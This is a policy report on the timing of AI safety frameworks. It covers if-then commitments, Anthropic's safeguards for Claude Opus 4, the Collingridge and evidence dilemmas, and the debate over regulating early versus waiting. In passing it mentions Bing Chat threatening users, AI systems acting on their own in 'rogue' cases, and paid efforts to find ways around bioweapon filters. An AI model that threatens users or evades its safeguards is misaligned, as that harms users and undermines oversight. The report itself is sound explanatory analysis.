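# Adopting AI safety frameworks early: what is learned and what gets locked in

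## What AI safety frameworks are, and why their timing is disputed

An AI safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and responding when it finds them. Most companies with one are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The frameworks cover severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Companies usually write the rules before any model has clearly shown the dangerous capability.

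The number of companies with an AI safety framework more than doubled in 2025, but it remained uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). People who agree about that uncertainty disagree about how to respond. Some would adopt imperfect rules now and correct them along the way. Others fear that the errors in those rules will remain even after people know better.

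### One threshold, from promise to safeguard

Most frameworks center on the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place." The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the promise takes effect. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing the idea in 2023 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. One goal was to create "forcing functions," since a company that has publicly tied its next model to certain protections has a strong reason to build them.

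For example, when the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its framework had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) counts an undergraduate science degree as such an education.

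Testers cannot have novices build real weapons, so they use indirect tests. One is the uplift trial, which measures how much a model with its safeguards off improves a novice's work toward a bioweapon, compared with a search engine or an older model. Biosecurity experts grade the results. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said Claude Opus 4 did significantly better than both Google search and earlier models. Some of the outside experts who probed the model for dangerous behavior also told the company that it was different in kind from anything they had tested before.

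Such results are hard to turn into a verdict. For a higher threshold, which concerns helping experts with new kinds of weapons, Anthropic used a set of "creative biology" questions from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45 percent and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, averaged 41 percent. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 10 percent. Yet Anthropic wrote in Opus 4's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, that it was unclear where to set a passing score. The company treated the result as only weak evidence that the new model was not much more dangerous than the old one.

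Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold. Its framework also required the stronger safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic added that acting early would let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

The safeguards addressed misuse and theft. Separate language models guard against misuse by checking what users type and what Claude writes, and blocking a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around these filters, and it can exempt vetted users with a legitimate need. The company also adopted more than 100 security controls to guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large,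 this limit gives defenders time to notice someone copying them.

Anthropic predicted that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect," and experience has supported that. In August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks on a later model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85 percent because the filters were stopping too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That month, a risk report, which is a developer's published assessment of its safeguards and the overall risk its models pose, disclosed a more serious problem. The bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Loosening the filters corrected a rule that was too strict, but the contractor gap was a failure to apply the rule at all,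 which even a well-chosen threshold cannot prevent.

Developers write their own risk reports, but an outside evaluator, a body independent of the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk assessments, can check them. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review only in narrow circumstances, mainly when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

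### Policies, standards and laws

Early oversight can take the form of a company's voluntary policy, a technical standard or a law. The most important difference for timing is how hard a rule is to replace once adopted, whether because of the money, time, politics or reputation involved.

A company can change its own policy at a board meeting. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. The framework went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anthropic reworded one threshold about five weeks after publishing it because readers found it ambiguous. Such revisions cost little money, but a company can weaken its policy just as easily, and this can reduce trust. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*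 (2026), note that some observers lost confidence in the company's promises when it dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. That commitment had always come with an escape clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments if rivals do not keep similar ones.

A technical standard is a shared specification that many organizations build or test to. It is harder to change, because an organization that moves alone may end up with products or results that are incompatible with everyone else's. Frontier AI has few formal standards so far, and Anthropic says there are no well-established organizations or procedures for outside review of risk reports. But informal standards can form when companies imitate each other. Williams and Freund point out that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that these companies will now copy its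 retreat without the new reporting duties that came with it. A board can therefore amend its own company's framework but may be unable to undo the framework's effects on the rest of the industry.

Law is usually the hardest kind of framework to revise, because a legislature has to vote again and companies that have paid to comply may prefer the rule they know. The difficulty depends a lot on how the law is drafted. Some AI laws use a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes such thresholds as often imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself as well as updating the number. A legislature can also add a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. In federal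 countries, rules can also change through preemption, in which a national law displaces state or local laws on the same matter.

The ranking is only rough, because legal force is a fair but sometimes poor guide to how durable a rule is. Durability depends on how many people must agree to change the rule and how much they have built on it. President Biden's executive order on AI had the authority of the US government behind it, but the next president rescinded it without needing anyone else's agreement.

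### Two meanings of "early deployment"

In this report, "early deployment" means putting oversight measures (tests, safeguards and reporting duties) into use while they are still crude. The AI industry also uses the phrase to mean releasing AI systems early to learn from their use, which causes some confusion in this debate.

Anthropic switched on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it knew that they were needed, and it released the model to the public. Public use then produced attacks on the filters, false alarms and other material for improving them. Release can also reveal dangerous users. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). A test before release can estimate what a model would do for such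 people, but it cannot identify them or show their methods.

Someone can favor adopting safety rules early and oppose releasing models early, or the reverse. A government might want reporting rules in force at once and the most capable models held back, while a company might release models quickly and keep poor records of what goes wrong. A release provides usable evidence only if someone documents what happens, for example in an incident report, which tells a regulator or the public about harm or a failure that nearly caused harm. An early release that goes wrong may harm members of the public, whereas a premature rule tends to burden developers and the users who wait longer for a product or never get it.

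### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its best-known form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that while a technology is young, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control becomes harder partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions adjust their behavior to a technology as it spreads, and that groups with an interest in keeping it form around it.

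Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite the dilemma, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment before it sets in. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected these remedies. Collingridge also favored choices that people can correct when they turn out to be wrong, a property he called corrigibility. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) counts him among the critics of the dilemma named after him.

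Experience since 1980 supports a milder version of it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. With air pollution, the physical mechanisms were familiar even when the machines were new, which helped. With nuclear power, competent operators ran a small number of plants, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. The article counts technologies whose capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" among the harder cases, and that is a fair description of general-purpose AI. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and in that respect frontier AI looks more like nuclear power.

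The same reasoning applies to the rules themselves. A rule is easiest to shape before anyone has seen how it works. By the time its faults are clear, companies may have hired staff to comply with it and officials may have staked their reputations on it. Path dependence means that earlier choices change the difficulty or likelihood of later ones. Lock-in is strong path dependence, in which people keep a choice they know is inferior because changing it would be too expensive or disruptive. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance choices can create "enduring path dependencies" and conclude that governments should take care over early design, though the same warning could equally support waiting.

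### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, with advisers from over 30 countries. Its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes what it calls the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too soon therefore risk "entrenching ineffective interventions," and those who wait for firm proof may expose the public to serious harm. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned only that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary," without the 2026 edition's added warning that such measures could become entrenched.

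Developers face the dilemma too. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. As a compromise, they work on some risks now and defer others until more is known about the capabilities behind them.

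The 2025 edition suggested if-then commitments as a possible way around the timing problem. A developer adopts the rule early but adds the expensive safeguards only when a test shows that a model needs them. This approach depends on the test, and the 2026 edition describes an "evaluation gap," in which pre-release results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people use it. Claude Opus 4 was roughly such a case. Its developer could not tell from the tests whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. Another developer with the same results and a less cautious rule could have done nothing.

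### From company policies to a national accord

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, by Williams and Freund's count. In 2025 the European Union issued a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with its AI Act, and California and New York passed laws that drew on the companies' frameworks. In September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

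There are three positions on when to adopt such rules. Supporters of early adoption argue that using imperfect oversight now produces the incident data, practical skill and institutions that lead to better rules. Advocates of waiting argue that rules written before anyone understands the technology will burden it and be hard to remove. Critics who want stricter oversight argue that weak early frameworks become the accepted norm and keep stronger ones from being adopted.

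## The case for adopting imperfect frameworks early and revising them

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the if-then commitment, has made the fullest argument for early adoption. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) begins with how long other industries took to learn to manage their risks. Karnofsky thinks AI developers could easily take decades to reach the same maturity through research alone.

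One reason is that older industries usually face a narrower problem. American nuclear regulators quantify the risk mainly of accidents that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators ask for studies of a drug's effects on health measures they specify in advance. There is no similarly short list of harms to assess for AI. For biological and chemical weapons alone, an assessor would need to know which steps of production a model can help with, for which weapons, and what kinds of people it can help. In 2024 nobody could study a model that clearly posed this danger because none existed, which is an acute case of the evidence dilemma.

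Some people would delay AI development until risk management matures, and others would delay regulation while development continues. To Karnofsky, both options look less attractive if the wait could last decades. He instead wants companies to treat early commitments as a "minimum viable product," the software industry's term for a first version just good enough to try out. A company would publish a rough commitment, apply it, notice what goes wrong and revise it. AI companies already develop their products this way, and he asks them to bring the same urgency to safety.

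Karnofsky expects early frameworks to be vague and poorly justified, so he would rather critics judge a company by how often it revises its framework and whether it lists open questions and eventually resolves them. Companies were doing only moderately well by that standard in 2024. Those that had frameworks had published few revisions, and many developers had no framework.

This standard is also convenient for the companies, and Karnofsky's essay discloses that he has financial exposure to two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president. He joined Anthropic to work on its framework in January 2025, a month after the essay appeared (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). These ties are a good reason to be skeptical when he asks critics to go easy on a lack of rigor. But he has also written that governments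 should eventually regulate developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves, and most of his argument rests on claims about how rules improve, which other people can check.

### How use is supposed to improve the rules

Applying a rule exposes ambiguities that are easy to miss when writing it. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky discusses a sample capability threshold that a model crosses if it gives a malicious person a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. A company releasing a real model has to settle these points and choose a test.

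Novices could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers instead use tests that are easier than the real task, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these questions probably can't guide someone through the real task, but the developer learns much less if the model does well.

Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 and with later models. In February 2026 it reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer trial in a physical laboratory, which also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Karnofsky had foreseen some of this difficulty in 2024. By using its framework,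 the company learned how long a model could remain in the uncertain zone and that the thresholds were much less clear than it had expected.

The forcing function Karnofsky hoped for in 2023 works partly through planning. If a company expects a model to reach a threshold in two years, it can work out what security it will need by then and start hiring. Karnofsky cites Anthropic's statement that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Anthropic says it developed its bioweapon filters to comply with its framework. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own.

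This account comes from an interested party, and we can't observe what Anthropic would have done without a framework. It might have built the filters anyway to protect its reputation. Still, the account is plausible, because such filters need cooperation from many teams with other priorities. A goal has to be achievable to help secure that cooperation, and in 2026 Karnofsky himself judged that some of Anthropic's later goals were not.

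Early practice can help legislators too. It is easier to require a test or safeguard that several companies already use than one that nobody has tried, since opponents cannot say that it is impossible. Informing regulation was part of the plan from the start. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR described company policies as a first step that developers could take themselves, and said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Karnofsky also doubts that voluntary promises will stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. On this view, much of the value of a voluntary framework comes from its contribution to later regulation. But companies choose which practices to try, so legislators who borrow from them may find plenty of easy measures and few that would seriously slow a company down.

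### Why waiting for evidence can keep it from appearing

The argument about evidence is stronger, because it doesn't depend on trusting companies' promises. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate. One of them, California's governor Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. The paper argues that the amount of evidence depends partly on the rules already in force.

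The main example is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes adopted an aggressive persona and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organizational choices behind them. Other developers and researchers could have learned from such a report, but publishing it was not in Microsoft's interest.

Companies may also avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns businesses about internal documents, such as an engineer's email about a possible design flaw, because an opposing lawyer can use them in court. Companies have lost cases this way, and the paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* as a precedent. A company that faces liability and has no duty to keep records therefore has a reason to know less about its product, or at least to leave less proof of what it knows, so a government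 that waits for evidence may wait a long time.

Casper and his coauthors distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is about process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because governments come to understand the technology through registration, risk assessments and incident reports.

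The paper lists 15 goals for such rules, which also include outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom had each fully met only one, a government institute for AI safety or security. Companies had not filled the gap voluntarily. In the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The developers averaged 31 percent for disclosing measures to reduce risk and 15 percent for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

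However, a duty to report does not guarantee good reports. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge evidence that compliance is low even in some mandatory systems in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work better when companies and regulators both want to fix the problem, or when the law protects those who come forward. Companies are probably least willing to report the failures that would embarrass them most, so reporting rules need a way to check compliance.

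Casper and his coauthors also answer two objections. The first is that the paperwork would burden developers. They reply that this burden is far lighter than that of substantive regulation, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of the work. The second is that process rules would lead to heavier ones. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. But process rules also create offices, budgets and compliance staff, which can outlast their usefulness.

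The two camps disagree less than this exchange suggests. Casper and his coauthors criticized a 2024 article in which 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy," and pointed out that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Many of the 17 then wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it. Both groups can therefore support early reporting rules. They have more to disagree about when a rule could stop a company from releasing a model, as an if-then commitment can. The case for gathering evidence early supports the testing requirements in such a commitment more strongly than the restrictions on the developer.

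### Choices made by default

The California report, which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, takes no position on any particular bill, but it uses path dependence as a reason to act early. If early choices persist, so do those made by default. The report's main example is the early internet, whose designers left security weaknesses that later proved hard to remove.

AI would still face some oversight if legislators wrote no rules for it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that disputes then tend to go to the courts, which apply older law one case at a time and usually after the harm. Companies have to guess what a judge will expect of them. The opportunity to set clearer rules may also pass, though nobody can predict when.

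Seat belts show the harm of adopting safety measures slowly. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. As late as 1984, 65 percent of Americans in a *Washington Post* poll opposed laws that would make people wear them. The report cites a government estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. It argues that society has much less time to settle the rules for AI. But seat belts were a known remedy for a known danger, whereas developers are still unsure which AI safeguards work.

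The report's tobacco case gives less support to early adoption. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line instead of stronger warnings, and weak federal rules displaced tougher state efforts. Path dependence is therefore a reason to adopt rules early only if they are reasonably good or easy to strengthen.

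The recommendations mostly follow from this. They include more disclosure of developers' safety practices and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. Incident reporting would begin with a short, precise list of harms, because a broad one could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Officials would review the reports and widen the list as they learned. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

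### Three ways to regulate without fixing the details

Karnofsky concedes that governments cannot copy the companies' method, because each change to a statute brings a new political fight, perhaps with a different balance of power. Handing the job to an agency does not remove the problem, since taking powers away from an agency may require a fight as well. He makes three suggestions for acting early despite this:

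- **Require the practice and leave the details open.** A law could make companies publish risk management practices with certain general features, such as outside audits, while the companies decide how to carry them out.
- **Build expertise before granting power.** A government could fund an institute that hires qualified people and publishes advice but cannot enforce it. Legislators could strengthen or weaken the institute later, depending partly on how much credibility it earned.
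- **Guide the courts.** A law could set out which lawsuits people may bring over actual or imminent harm, and how courts should approach them, while judges decide the individual cases.

Each option makes revision easier but has a drawback. Companies that fill in the details themselves can set weak requirements. An institute without enforcement powers depends on companies' cooperation, and a new government can close it. Courts can adapt to new facts, but they move slowly, and a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Karnofsky says none of the three is foolproof, but he prefers them to detailed requirements, which could commit a country to immature ideas about risk.

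### What the view predicts

If Karnofsky is right, we should see companies revise their frameworks often and answer questions that earlier versions left open. Frequent revision alone would be weak evidence, because a company that steadily weakens its promises also revises them often. The evidence would be stronger if the company could name something it learned that justifies each change, and if it sometimes tightened a rule even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

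In September 2024, Karnofsky also gave an example timeline in which more organizations would publish if-then commitments over the next one to two years. Formal standards and outside audits would then start to receive more emphasis, and in perhaps two years policymakers could begin writing regulations based on practices that had proved workable. Events have followed a different order. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, while Anthropic was still piloting outside review in February 2026. These laws require developers to publish frameworks, much as Karnofsky's first suggestion would. They are not yet evidence that legislators will require a demanding safeguard because companies have tried it and found it practical.

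The claim about evidence can also be tested. If it is right, early reporting rules should reveal failures that companies would otherwise have kept private, and regulators or developers should change something in response. Reports that nobody uses would count against the view, as would serious incidents that the system misses and journalists later uncover.

Rapid AI progress is the hardest test of the case for adopting frameworks early. Karnofsky warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, if-then commitments might not be developed enough to contain them. Even if early use is the fastest way to learn how to write good rules, it could still be too slow.

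## The case for waiting until the risks are better understood

Advocates of waiting agree that early choices persist, but they see this as a reason to delay. If a rule is likely to stay in force for years, they want its writers to understand the technology first.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, made this argument in its March 2025 review of the draft California report. The draft recommended "anticipatory governance," or acting on a technology's risks before they fully appear. The group called this a fallacy well known to historians, in which people looking back at a problem tend to assume that earlier decision-makers knew what we know now and could have acted on it.

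### What regulators could have known in 1975

The draft described a missed opportunity to secure the internet in about 1975. By the review's count, that was six years before engineers defined the Internet protocol and 15 years before the public could use the network. The Bell telephone monopoly was still in place, and knowledge about software flaws and encryption was only beginning to spread. The draft attributed much of the insecurity of the time to disorganized operating systems, so regulators would have had to control software and hardware as well as networks. They would have been doing this to protect a global public medium that nobody was planning to build.

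Governments backed an official set of networking standards called OSI, which failed. The internet's engineers succeeded by releasing code that worked. The Internet Governance Project thinks early control of the internet would mostly have served groups that were already powerful. Telephone companies would have protected their revenue, authoritarian governments would have kept out unwanted information, and copyright owners would have restricted file copying.

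The group concludes from this history that path dependence is a reason to wait. Choices made "in utter ignorance" limit what better-informed people can do later, so society should respond to problems as they arise.

The final California report kept the internet example, but the review makes a good case that 1975 was too early. It is less convincing about AI today, because it accepts that anticipation can work over three or four years, and a company preparing safeguards for its next few models is acting within that period. The review also said there was no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" for threats such as malware. About a year later, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose cyber capabilities *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls unprecedented. The review underestimated the threat, although its mistake also supports its claim that AI is hard to predict.

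### Rules that describe last year's technology

Lawmakers can only describe the systems they know about. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* that the EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which ran to more than 100 pages, never used the words "large language model" or "generative." At the time, policymakers were mainly worried about discrimination and surveillance. Early American laws were narrow too, covering matters such as undisclosed bots in elections and AI assessment of job interviews.

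An early draft of the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The EU added them before it adopted the Act in 2024, while the text was still easier to change.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described a similar problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. Future models may be able to learn new skills while they work. If they do this by processing far more text at once, with their weights unchanged, today's methods of governance would need little revision. But they could also update their weights as they go, and then the results of a test before release might soon no longer apply to the model people are using. Ball doesn't want to write laws that assume either design. He also expects compute thresholds to become outdated.

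Legal definitions are also unsettled. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that formal systems for verifying AI safety need clear definitions and stable institutions, which do not exist yet.

A premature rule could even make it harder to reduce the danger it is meant to address. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with their users' intentions. If that is right, a limit on model size could keep developers from building safer systems.

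Their historical example is nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts," and safety rules favored the same designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either safety or efficiency. Regulation was probably not the only cause, since the US Navy had already chosen light water for its submarines, but it made changing course harder.

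### Companies that can afford to comply

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, emphasizes the cost of compliance. In his statement to a House subcommittee, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he quotes the maxim that "paperwork favors the powerful." A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over a lot of revenue, while a start-up may have to choose between hiring a compliance officer and hiring an engineer.

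A company that has paid to comply with a rule has a reason to defend it, because repeal would spare newer rivals that expense. The rule gains wealthy supporters whether or not it reduces any risk. This makes it politically harder to revise, even if the legal procedure is simple.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout complains that large AI companies have asked for a regulator dedicated to AI, immunity from laws against collusion, and preemption of state laws. These requests suggest that the companies want to shape new rules, but they are weaker evidence that the companies would defend outdated ones.

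The argument is also stronger against broad laws than against safety frameworks. Thierer's main concern was the more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the United States in 2025, many of which defined terms such as "high risk" differently. Rules for frontier developers can exempt small companies. High costs can also create pressure to revise a law as well as to keep it. Colorado's governor, for example, asked Congress to override state AI laws, including Colorado's own, and the state's legislators delayed the Colorado law.

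### How politics can lock in a technology

Early rules may also affect the kinds of AI that companies build. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) explains how market competition and politics can together have this effect.

As an industry grows, it gains political influence through employees who vote, money for campaigns and a message that may appeal to the public. The first companies in the market gain this influence first. If a rival with a different technical approach is about to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favor their own. Rivals expect this, so they stay close to the leaders' technology. The industry then leaves other approaches unexplored, including some that might have been better.

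Lock-in can come from lobbying or, more benignly, from people getting better at using whatever they adopt first. Callander sees no such benefit when lobbying is the cause.

Ball's worry about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, may be an example. Such models might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might turn out to be a terrible idea, and Ball says we don't know enough to choose. A rule that developers could satisfy only by running a model on their own servers would rule out open-source models despite that uncertainty.

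The chapter does not test Callander's theory on AI. Its best real example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. This example shows how quickly a new industry can turn market value into political spending, but it does not show that the spending locked in a particular technology.

### Relying on liability and existing law

If early rules are likely to be wrong, one alternative is to let companies proceed and deal with harm when it occurs. Thierer calls this "try-first," in contrast to Europe's "regulate-first." Companies would still be subject to many laws. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, a statement to another House subcommittee, lists rules against deceptive practices, civil rights laws, product recalls, laws on defective products and the common law, which judges develop case by case.

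This is close to the Trump administration's position. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, said in September 2026 that product liability should discipline AI companies and that the government should not set up an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

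Liability has an advantage over regulation when little is known about the risks, because a court can examine a failure that has happened instead of having to predict one. A company that expects to pay for damage also has a reason to use what it knows about its own product, which may be more than any official knows. Bryan and Teodoridis find that economic theory mostly favors liability over bans when the dangers of competing technologies are uncertain.

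Someone still has to decide how much liability AI companies should bear. Companies race to release unsafe products if liability is too weak, but if it is too strong they abandon useful research, because they would bear most of the losses and receive only part of the benefit to society. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt US law covers cases in which AI systems act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects disputes over who will pay.

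In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) supports liability but denies that it is an argument against regulation. Europe is combining the two. Its strict product liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026, alongside the AI Act. Liability alone can also discourage companies from recording dangers, as Casper and his coauthors warned. The choice between lawsuits and reporting duties is therefore partly false, and many advocates of waiting accept both.

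Another option is voluntary private standards. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) prefer these because industry can update them faster than a legislature can amend a law. They concede that companies can ignore such standards or capture the bodies that write them.

### How much early regulation the skeptics accept

Opposition to all new rules is less common than the rhetoric suggests. President Trump came close to it in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he still opposed anything that would "control and stifle" it (Hürriyet Daily News, *'US opposes globalist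 regulation of AI'*, 2026).

Most of the policy analysts are more moderate. Thierer would allow Congress to consider transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. The Internet Governance Project welcomed the California draft's proposal to protect outside researchers who test AI models. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, supports "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns" in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

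Ball has the most detailed plan. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he thought its liability provisions were premature, but he supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. *Be It Enacted*, the federal law he proposes in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, would require the largest AI developers to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. It would also require companies with widely used language models to publish how they intend those models to behave. Ball does not want the law to prescribe how developers make their models safe, because he expects such requirements to cause more problems than they solve.

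In return, for three years, states could not pass new laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. This "learning period" would end automatically, while the disclosure duties would remain. Ball therefore specifies how long to wait, which many calls for patience do not. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his later views deserve the same caution as Karnofsky's.

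A three-year pause would also stop states from learning by trying different laws. Richards, a witness at the same 2025 hearing as Thierer, argued that uncertainty about AI is a reason to let states experiment. Thierer replies that the experiment fails when one or two large states effectively set the rules for everyone. His concern is fair in California's case, but a national pause would leave even fewer rules to compare.

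### What waiting leaves in place

As the Collingridge dilemma implies, waiting also entrenches products, habits and companies with political power. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart compare reliance on old laws to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They argue that the United States never properly regulated the online markets on which AI now depends, and that this led to concentrated power and secrecy. The Internet Governance Project interprets much the same history as rapid innovation with problems fixed along the way.

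Callander's theory supports this objection as much as it supports waiting. Society learns about AI mainly by using it, but that use also makes the industry larger and more influential. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it. Callander therefore describes regulation as a race and warns that delay makes the problem harder.

Advocates of waiting can reply that an industry's strength is a poor reason to write a bad rule, especially if the industry will help write it. Callander's own remedies are compatible with this reply. They include giving an agency clear authority over AI before anyone knows the detailed rules, and keeping the industry too divided to act as a single lobby. But these remedies require acting early, so the reply justifies postponing detailed requirements more than postponing institutions.

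In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the administration ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) reports that weeks later, officials had still not formally explained why they imposed the restrictions or why they lifted them. Bailey blames the lack of agreed standards and of a capable institution.

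Ball saw the episode as an example of bad regulation, whereas Bailey thought it resulted from too little preparation. Ball had warned that a supposedly voluntary testing order would become compulsory licensing in practice, and in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) he wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Both views can be right, because a government that intends to wait may still act when a model alarms it, and it will then have to improvise.

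### Harms that nobody can correct afterward

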